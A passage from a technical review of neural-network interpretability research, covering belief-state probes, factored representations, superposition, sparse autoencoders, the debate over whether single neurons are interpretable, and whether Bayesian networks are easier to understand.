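where n is the number of data points. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 then gets a weight of 0.5, while a direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. The probe relies mostly on a direction in which the activations hardly vary and which the network may not use at all. Ridge regression uses a positive λ. If λ/n is 0.01, the two weights become 0.495 and 0.099.

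Emneby and colleagues compared both kinds of probe with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that trains directions for their effect on the output. All errors are mean squared errors:

| Method | Error in decoding the belief state | Error in the output after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

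The most accurate decoder was by far the worst at identifying what the network uses. Its plane in activation space was 89.8° from the one that Distributed Alignment Search found, compared with 28.9° for the ridge regression's plane.

Emneby and colleagues picked the value of λ that gave the best interventions, which favours ridge regression somewhat. Still, adjusting one number would hardly reduce the error a hundredfold unless the network contained a usable representation of the belief state. The network therefore passes the intervention test, at least just before the output layer, where they intervened. At that point, changing the belief state is equivalent to changing the next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses its belief state to compute later ones.

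### Five hidden processes in one sequence

Real data have many hidden variables. A network could represent their joint distribution or a separate distribution for each one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed so that these two options require very different numbers of dimensions.

The training data came from five processes run side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, each producing one of three symbols per step, and two were Bloch Walks, each producing one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, numbered from 0 to 431. The transformer received only these numbers, so it was not told that token 347, for example, stood for five separate symbols. It had to predict the next token in sequences of eight.

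For each process, or factor, the researchers calculated a predictive vector, which holds all the information in the past that bears on the future. For Mess3, this is the belief state. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate a Bloch Walk, and its predictive vector is a point in a disc, not a list of hidden-state probabilities. The two Bloch Walks among the five factors therefore test whether networks represent what they need for prediction, even when that isn't a posterior over a latent variable.

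Only two of each vector's three components can vary freely, so separate beliefs about five factors need 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint distribution needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

A single linear regression from the activations after the last layer recovered all five predictive vectors accurately. This doesn't distinguish the two options, because a joint representation also contains the separate beliefs. The researchers therefore counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations:

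| Representation | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Joint distribution (prediction) | 135 |
| Separate factors (prediction) | 10 |
| Transformer before training | about 100 |
| Transformer after training | 11 |

The main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the whole joint representation. A version with 480 dimensions had ample room for it but still used few of them.

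### Whether the factors are at right angles

To find the directions that represented each factor, the researchers varied its symbols while holding the other four sequences fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, then found the main directions of the remaining variation. After training, the five factors needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when measured together. Before training, the sum of the separate measurements was far larger than the joint one, which means that the factors shared directions.

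Shai and colleagues treat the near-match between 14 and 12 as a sign that the factors occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning subspaces at right angles to each other. This inference is too strong, because dimensions add up whenever subspaces have no direction in common. For example, two lines that cross at 10° span two dimensions but are far from perpendicular.

They also measured the overlap between two subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between them, which gives 0 for perpendicular lines and 0.97 for lines at 10°. Each factor's first two directions span a plane, and the overlap between these planes fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of factors. The two directions were also enough to recover most of the geometry of the predictive vectors. Each factor was therefore localised to a plane instead of a unit.

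Some of the result follows from the output that the network has to produce. When the factors are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum:

log P(token) = log P(symbol 1) + … + log P(symbol 5)

Apart from a rescaling step, the last part of a transformer is linear until the final softmax, so it can build these sums by adding a separate contribution for each factor. This takes only twelve dimensions, two for each three-symbol factor and three for each four-symbol factor. The trained network's 11 dimensions are compatible with both this explanation and separate beliefs. The result is still not trivial under this explanation, because the network had to learn from the token numbers which five parts each token had. The learned token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, already had about twelve substantial dimensions, which grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols.

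Simpler recurrent networks behaved similarly, though less neatly. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in networks with 32 units, and about 16 in networks with 64 units. The researchers did not intervene on the activations. Their regression discarded the weakest directions, which gives some protection against the problem that Emneby and colleagues identified, but they chose the cutoff based on decoding accuracy rather than its effect on the output.

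### When the factors depend on each other

In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which the symbol from each process set the transition probabilities of the next. The processes were no longer independent, but an observer who sees a token learns all five symbols and can still update the belief about each process separately. Ten dimensions are therefore still enough, and the trained transformer again used about ten.

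When the data are noisy, a separate belief about each hidden variable is not enough. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight and reports both results, but half the time the report is a random choice among the four combinations. After a report of two heads, each coin has a probability of 0.75 of being heads, and the probability that both are heads is 0.625. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives only 0.5625. The results are correlated given the report, because the report is either true about both coins or uninformative about both.

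Shai and colleagues created the same problem by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the network compressed its activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near ten with up to 5% noise, but with more noise it slowly added dimensions and its predictions improved.

They conclude that transformers have a bias towards separate factors even when this harms prediction. The networks clearly went through a stage with few dimensions, but such a bias isn't needed to explain it. Separate beliefs capture most of the predictable structure, and training may learn the strongest patterns first. Either way, a partly trained network can have a good estimate for each variable and poor estimates for their combinations, as in the forward pass that gave the wheel-and-roof unit the wrong probability.

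### Trees of hidden variables

Pictures and sentences have parts within parts, and researchers imitate this by generating data from trees. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model. A class label produces a group of high-level features, each of these produces a group of lower-level features, and so on down to the visible input. Each label or feature can produce any of m equivalent groups, called synonyms.

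They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions, and measured how far a layer's activations moved when they swapped synonyms:

sensitivity = (average squared change after a swap) / (average squared difference between two random inputs)

A score of 0 means that the layer responds identically to synonyms, so its activations depend only on the hidden feature that the synonyms share. Layer 2 became insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, layer 3 to swaps at the next level, and so on up the tree. The networks reached this state with the same amount of data that they needed to classify new inputs. That amount was about

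(number of classes) × m^(number of levels)

For three levels of paired features, eight classes and eight synonyms, this is 4,096 examples out of nearly 17 million possible inputs. Fully connected networks with more layers than the tree had levels needed a similar number of examples, while networks with only one hidden layer needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

The networks learned the hidden features through correlations with the class label. When Cagnetta and colleagues changed the rules to remove these correlations, deep networks in some cases performed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of the possible inputs. The data still had a hidden tree, and the architecture still matched it. Evidently, a network can fail to learn the hidden variables even when its architecture suits them.

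Sensitivity is measured over whole layers, so it doesn't show whether any unit corresponds to a feature. It also leaves out uncertainty, because each visible group in this model has only one possible parent, so every posterior probability is 0 or 1. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) uses a different kind of tree, in which small clusters of data points merge into larger ones and each merger adds a latent variable. The paper reports that linear probes can decode these variables from a trained network's activations, but this doesn't show that individual units correspond to them.

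### Comparing networks with belief propagation

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun and colleagues included uncertainty about the root. Their trees had four levels and 16 visible symbols, and the researchers could weaken the links in the upper levels so that the symbols no longer determined the root. Belief propagation then gave the exact probability of each possible root. They trained transformers only on the correct root for each example, but the networks' outputs closely matched these probabilities.

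We would expect this from the cross-entropy loss alone, so the tests on unfamiliar data are more informative. The researchers trained a network on trees with one strength of upper-level links and tested it on trees with another. Belief propagation makes characteristic mistakes when run with the wrong link strength, and the network was as accurate as belief propagation run with the strength from the training data. On sequences of uniformly random symbols, which look nothing like the training data, the network's probabilities still correlated strongly with those from belief propagation, though with more scatter.

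Garnier-Brun and colleagues also examined networks they had trained to fill in a missing symbol. Using the activations for one visible symbol, small two-layer probes could identify its parent after the network's first layer, its grandparent after the second, and so on, though less accurately for more distant ancestors. The same probes did worse on earlier layers, so their accuracy didn't come from the probes alone. This order resembles the upward pass of belief propagation. The researchers also constructed a transformer by hand that carries out belief propagation in the same number of layers, but they don't present it as an exact explanation of the trained networks. Because two-layer probes can also extract information that no single direction carries, the result shows which layers contain the information but not which units hold it.

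A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with links between matching stages. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports that Mei proved U-Nets can effectively approximate belief propagation when removing noise from tree-generated data. The shrinking half resembles belief propagation's upward messages, and the enlarging half resembles its downward messages. Mei's theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but the 2024 paper left open whether training finds them.

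### Uncertainty spread over a hidden layer

Most of these experiments used transformers or convolutional networks. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) mainly studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, which are closer to the networks in Schlesinger's derivation. They used nine tasks from research on perception, such as combining two noisy measurements of the same quantity.

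Suppose that one measurement is 10 with a variance of 1 and the other is 14 with a variance of 4. The best estimate gives the more reliable measurement four times the weight:

(10/1 + 14/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 10.8

The variance of this estimate is 1/(1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Orhan and Ma trained their networks to predict the true quantity, using squared error, so a network had to output the estimate, 10.8, but the training did not directly require it to retain the variance, 0.8.

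To test whether the hidden layer had kept the variance of its estimate, the researchers froze the trained layer and fed its output, along with a third measurement, into a new network. If the first two measurements give an estimate of 10.8 with a variance of 0.8, and the third measurement is 16 with the same variance, the best combined estimate is halfway between 10.8 and 16. Without the variance of the first estimate, the new network couldn't calculate how far to move towards 16. The combined network performed almost optimally, so the hidden layer had kept most of the information about uncertainty.

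The hidden layer encoded uncertainty in its overall pattern of activity. In one task, more reliable inputs made the layer sparser, so fewer units were active but those units responded more strongly. Input strength had a correlation of 0.81 with sparsity but only 0.09 with average hidden activity. In a different task, where the network had to judge whether two measurements had the same cause, average activity carried the uncertainty instead. Individual units responded to both the measured quantity and its reliability, so one unit's activation was not enough to determine either. Orhan and Ma also found that replacing the linear output layer with one that divides by total activity moved the uncertainty from sparsity to average activity.

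The experiments included a control that many later studies lack, in which the weights into the hidden layer were random and fixed and only the output weights were trained. These networks did much worse than fully trained ones, and their error in the measurement-combining task was more than double the optimal error. The fully trained networks also generalized to new conditions. One network, trained on just 50 examples in which both measurements were always equally reliable, weighted the measurements roughly correctly when one was up to five times as strong as the other.

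### Tests of single hidden units

There are a few recent experiments on individual units in ordinary multilayer networks. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) generated data in up to 50 clusters, each with its own rule for the target, and found that single hidden units came to specialise in one cluster. The paper measures specialisation as the share of a unit's total activation energy that comes from its own cluster. A unit that responds equally to 50 clusters scores 0.02, and one that responds only to its own cluster scores 1.

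This is direct evidence that a hidden unit can match a known hidden variable without being designed to. But the clusters are mutually exclusive, so using one unit per cluster is a natural way to apply a different rule in each. The score also measures only when a unit is active, not whether its activation equals the probability of the cluster.

Even a simple task can produce hidden units that mix variables. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) trained small networks to sort points in a plane into four classes. In one network, two of the four units in the first layer depended mainly on one coordinate each, and the other two combined both. In a smaller network, two units followed one coordinate each and one combined both. The paper also notes that whether a unit counts as mixed depends on our choice of axes. A unit that responds to points in the north-east mixes two variables if we describe positions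 by north and east, but follows a single variable if we rotate the axes by 45°.

If we know how the data were generated, we can tell which axes to use, unless the model would generate the same data after a rotation of its hidden variables. In the experiments with five processes, each factor was best described by a plane, which takes at least two units to represent. Most of the evidence therefore favours the view that layers carry posterior information, with separate subspaces for factors that an observer can track separately. Training can produce one unit for each variable on suitable data, but none of these experiments suggests that it usually does.

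### From synthetic data to natural data

The models that generated the data in these experiments are tiny compared with the world. The processes Shai and colleagues used in 2024 had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. A full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model would have to compress it. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior to compare with the compressed version.

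*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) adds a known variable to realistic text. A teacher model generated the text while a hidden process with eight states steered the teacher's internal features, and a student model was then trained on that text. A ridge regression could recover the posterior over the eight states from the student's activations, although with more noise than an ideal observer would have. A control model trained only on ordinary text did poorly on the posterior, though it predicted the current state better than chance.

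A second control was trained on the eight states just as often as the student, but not on the rules for moving between them. Its R² was only about 0.08 below the student's, so most of the student's success probably came from identifying the current state from the recent text, and only a small part from combining that evidence with the rules.

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models* compared its theory of tree-structured data with the outputs of a trained U-Net that added noise to ImageNet photographs and then removed it. As the theory predicted, a little noise changed the details but usually left the picture's class unchanged. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes similar experiments on text from WikiText. These results suggest that natural data have some of the structure of the artificial trees, but they don't identify hidden variables in the activations.

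Emneby and colleagues also ran their intervention test on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of well-known people. They replaced the activation along one direction with its value for a person born in another decade, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. Without intervention, the typical error was about 3.7 decades. Directions from ordinary regression left it unchanged, ridge regression reduced it to 2.7, and Distributed Alignment Search, which trains its direction for this purpose, reduced it to 2.5. In the Mess3 network, the equivalent interventions produced almost exactly the right output.

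## What single units and learned features respond to in trained networks

With synthetic data, researchers compared a unit's activation with an exact posterior probability. They can't do this for photographs or web text because nobody knows the true latent variables behind them. A weaker test is whether single units are easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of units, as they should be if a trained network computes with the variables of its corresponding Bayesian network.

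In an early image classifier they were, by a wide margin. Researchers disagree more about language models. Many stopped studying single units and looked for features spread across many units, and in late 2026 some of these researchers argued that this had been a mistake.

### What rotating a layer changes

Take two hidden units whose 0/1 variables, z₁ and z₂, have averages of 0.8 and 0.3. Rotating this pair of activations by 45° gives two new numbers:

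(0.8 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.78 and (0.3 − 0.8)/√2 = −0.35

If we build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights, the network computes the same function as before. The new numbers still have a probabilistic definition, because −0.35 is the average of (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which can be −0.71, 0 or 0.71. However, this quantity is not a node of the Bayesian network. Any weighted sum of units is the average of some quantity, so the Bayesian interpretation favours single units only if it matters that the quantity is a node.

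Single units might also be expected to be special for a reason unrelated to probability, which is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately. If a concept has its own unit, the network can set weak evidence for that concept to zero without disturbing other concepts. This is harder when a mixture of units represents the concept. So finding that single units represent concepts well would fit the Bayesian reading but would not favor it over an ordinary deterministic account.

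### The rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, ran the test on AlexNet, a convolutional network for classifying images. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, with most of the labels marking individual pixels. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then marked the parts of each image where the unit was above that level, and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

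score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of them)

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the dogs in the images cover 200, and the two areas share 50 pixels, the unit's score for "dog" is 50/250, or 0.2. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept. This threshold is low, since this unit would pass with only 12 of its 100 pixels on a dog, but a unit that marked 0.5% of the pixels at random would score no more than 0.005.

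Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. This result contradicts an earlier study that found no difference between high-level units and random combinations of them.

The rotation can't change the network's accuracy if the next layer undoes it. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet that had 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of concepts with a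 detector dropped in both.

A random rotation is a weak baseline, though. In a layer of 256 units, each new direction typically gives any one unit a weight of about 1/16, so the other 255 units swamp the signal from a concept that had its own unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* instead compares units with principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs, explanations based on single units were less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components. Both findings can hold, because units can be much better than random directions without being the best directions available.

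### What Network Dissection says about probability

Human raters agreed on an interpretation for most units in the scene network's fifth convolutional layer (194 of 256). For these units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions that people had written.

The match depended heavily on training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concepts, but one that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. Another version used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. This version was slightly more accurate than the original (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the activations. Shen and Cremers's derivation covers batch normalisation, so the units of both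 networks have equally well-defined random variables, although people can name fewer of them in the batch-normalised network.

Network Dissection also doesn't test whether any activation is a probability, because it uses only whether an activation is in the top 0.5%. Testing this would require checking calibration. Among image patches where a unit's activation corresponds to a 70% chance of a dog, about 70% should contain one. AlexNet's units are ReLUs, whose scale is arbitrary, so the test would first need a rule for converting activations into probabilities.

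### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1, another early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under the Bayesian reading, we can still define its variable as 1 for "cat face or car front" and 0 otherwise. But we can't tell from a value of 1 which of the two is in the picture, and a later unit that receives no other information will respond the same way to both.

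The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause. The earlier pair of units with activations p + q and p − q mixed two diseases, even though two units were enough to represent them separately.

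Here is superposition with three features and two units. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120° from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two activations are the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. To read a feature back out, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU:

| Features present | Activations | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
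|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when only one feature is present, even though neither unit represents a single feature. It fails when features occur together, and in the last row the three features cancel out. How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, only 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each is present half the time.

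Superposition of this kind fits badly with a Bayesian network that has one binary variable per unit. Suppose the units are tanh units, exactly one feature is present, and all three features are equally common. (A tanh activation can only approach 1, but the difference is negligible.) The forward pass always identifies the feature. In the corresponding Bayesian network, each activation is the mean of a variable that is either −1 or +1. When A is present, the second variable is equally likely to be −1 or +1. When B is present, the first is −1 with probability 0.75 and the second is +1 with probability 0.93. A draw of (+1, +1) could come from any of the three features, and the best guess from a single draw is right only 80% of the time overall.

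The forward pass comes closest to the Bayesian network when the hidden variables are nearly certain, whereas the code in the table relies on intermediate values such as 0 and −0.5. Other codes could use values near −1 and +1, since two such variables have four patterns, enough for three features and "none". But to the extent that a trained network stores features as in the table, its activations carry information in their exact values, and replacing them with random draws would destroy that information.

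### Sparse autoencoders as latent-variable models

If the features don't line up with the units, we have to find their directions. A popular method is to use sparse autoencoders, the extra networks that Heap and colleagues tried on trained and random transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a second latent-variable model, and its data are the first network's activations.

The model assumes that an activation vector x is a weighted sum of feature directions plus noise:

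x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + noise

Each direction dⱼ has length 1, and there are usually many more features than units. The strengths zⱼ are the latent variables. They can't be negative, and their prior distribution makes small values much more likely than large ones, with a density proportional to exp(−αz). If the noise follows a bell curve with variance s² in every direction, the most probable strengths for a given x are those that minimise

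|x − b − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where λ = 2s²α

This is the standard training loss for a sparse autoencoder: a reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. The sum over the directions dⱼ is the decoder. Finding the best strengths exactly would take a separate optimisation for every x, so the encoder estimates them in one pass:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

The encoder has the same role as the recognition network in a Helmholtz machine, and a similar weakness. In the example with three features, the correct strengths are (1, 0, 0) when only A is present and (1, 1, 0) when A and B are present. No encoder of this form can produce the correct strengths for each feature alone and for every pair. The strength for A would have to stay at 1 when we add B or C, so the encoder's weights for A would have to be orthogonal to the directions of both B and C. Those two directions span the plane, so the weights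 for A would all be zero, and its strength would be the same for every input. Exact inference here requires weighing the features against each other as explanations of the activations, but a single layer of ReLUs computes each strength separately.

The training loss also keeps only one pattern of feature strengths and discards the uncertainty about it. Variational mean field gives a probability for each latent variable, but an encoder output of 0.5 means that the feature is present at half strength, not that it has an even chance of being present.

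A sparse autoencoder's features are possible causes of a network's activations, but not necessarily of the photograph or text the network receives as input. They are also not the variables that Schlesinger's derivation assigns to the units. If these features turned out to be the right variables for understanding a network, that would be evidence against interpreting it one unit at a time.

### Whether the features are stable

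The exponential prior isn't a bell curve, so it rules out the rotations that kept the two-abilities model of test scores from having a unique solution. In practice, sparse autoencoders still learn different features when they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), varied only those weights and found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Some versions of the method produced more consistent features than others.

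The learned features also depend on the autoencoder's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some could replace similar features already in the smaller autoencoder. Others improved its reconstructions when added, so it had been missing information. The team also trained another sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a large autoencoder, and found that many of its features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

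The penalty on strengths helps explain why. Suppose that "red" and "round" have perpendicular directions and that an object has a strength of 1 for each. Using both features gives a total strength of 2. A dedicated feature for "red and round", halfway between the two directions, reproduces the activations with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. An autoencoder with spare features can therefore lower its loss by giving common combinations their own features, whether or not the network treats those combinations as single things.

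This is a form of the identifiability problem, and it affects how we should report a feature. Saying that "the network has an Einstein feature" only describes one autoencoder of a certain size. It is better to report that moving the activations in a particular direction makes the network mention Einstein, because that is a claim about the network that someone with a different autoencoder could check.

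### Causal tests of learned features

One causal test of a sparse autoencoder replaces the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much performance drops. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This suggests that the autoencoders left out much of what the model used.

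Another test is to add a feature's direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering language models like this and found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts. Some features may well have clear causal effects, but a feature that people can name does not necessarily have them.

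### Back to single units

Researchers moved from units to learned features partly because features seemed sparser, with fewer of them involved in each computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the units in a transformer's feed-forward layers are just as sparse as the features of sparse autoencoders. They used the units directly, without a second model, to trace which parts of a model cause a given output. Sparsity makes an explanation shorter but doesn't by itself make the units in it understandable.

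In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the much stronger claim that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to architectural problems and weak tools. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

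Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire also audited a language model, Qwen3-32B. They counted each unit's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimated that about 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata treats this as a single job that branched out, but someone who saw only the finished unit might count two.

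*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, reports more demanding tests on a larger Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the studied activations to zero for each prediction raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each unit. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, because even a vague description such as "shipwrecks" would suffice for a unit about the Titanic. A causal test is more impressive. Disabling a unit damages the model's predictions, and activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least where the unit was strongly active.

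Tigges and colleagues still found some units that were genuinely polysemantic. They also argue that the inputs that activate a unit may look unrelated until we know how the network uses the unit's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One unit is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper, the author is John, and in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

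In the terms of a Bayesian network, a description of what activates a unit concerns the arrows from its parents, and "John comes next" concerns the arrows to its children. The second description is much simpler here, and it suits the idea of a hidden variable as an intermediate event on the way to an output better than the idea of an inferred cause. However, the units of these language models are not the kind that Schlesinger or Shen and Cremers analysed. Each multiplies two weighted totals, after passing one of them through a smooth function:

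a = t₁σ(t₁) × t₂

Neither derivation assigns a random variable to such a product. A unit can therefore have a clear meaning without the probabilistic definition, and the reverse is also possible. In an informal note on reverse-engineering networks, Olah compares units and feature directions to the variables of a computer program, and the whole "John" example fits that comparison without any probabilities.

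### How many units one prediction needs

A pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 models. It measured how many of the most active units a model must keep for each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of models without separate expert subnetworks, larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number:

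| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every unit had a perfect one-line description, reading the descriptions of the 286,000 units behind a single token would take about 80 hours at one per second. If 3% of those units were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit, that would be nearly 9,000 units. People can understand each part of a model without understanding why it produced a particular word, so they also need a way to find the units that matter for a specific question.

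Some researchers doubt that the parts are so clear. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

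Single units are proving useful in practice. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected units by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these units worked about as well as using methods that require training. The units usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text.

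### Where the field stands

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. DeepMind's team switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

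These decisions don't refute Cammarata. A team could agree that most units are readable and still have more pressing work, and Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present safety problems. But neither team's new programme depends on finding a list of the network's true variables.

Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the "intermediate latent variables" in a model's reasoning. If someone asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "France" would be such a variable. It is latent because the question never mentions France, but it need not have its own hidden unit or be a node in any Bayesian network.

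## Whether a network in Bayesian form is easier to understand

Translating a neural network into a Bayesian network, a form with a reputation for being easy to understand, can help with some parts of interpretation but not others. The Bayesian form always provides a joint distribution over the network's variables. It provides a useful map of which variables depend on which only if many of the possible arrows are missing, and it never provides names for the variables.

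### The argument from labels

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that Bayesian networks are no easier to interpret than deep learning systems. His example is a small network in the style of Judea Pearl, who pioneered Bayesian networks, and its diagram seems easy to understand. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

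However, the same diagram and code could describe a person's sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. If we replace the variable names with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but nobody can tell from the diagram whether it describes sidewalks or sleep.

The argument rests on these premises:

- Interpreting a model means working out what its internal variables correspond to in the world.
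- A Bayesian network's calculations don't use the names of its nodes.
- Without the names, finding out what a node stands for is the same problem as finding out what a hidden unit stands for, and we are no better at solving it.

Wentworth concludes that neural networks are no less interpretable than Bayesian networks. People may trust a node called "tree" without checking that it tracks trees, whereas with an unnamed unit it is at least obvious that we don't know what it represents.

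The computer scientist Drew McDermott, quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), raised this worry in 1976, long before deep learning. He criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and advised them to call such a part "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

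The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Wentworth admits that causal models aren't meant to connect labels to real objects, but says that interpretability is about making this connection. On a broader definition of interpretability, we can still learn something from the sprinkler network without its variable names. For example, once we know the fourth variable (wetness), the first (season) gives no further information about the fifth (slipperiness).

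The third premise also needs a limit. One commenter objected that names come with the data, since a column of rain gauge measurements is about rain whatever we call it. The fair comparison is therefore between hidden units and latent variables, which nobody has measured.

### Replies and concessions

A later review of the post called its title too strong, because a Bayesian network may need far fewer parameters than a neural network for the same problem. A Bayesian network with five parameters is easier to understand than a neural network with 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither.

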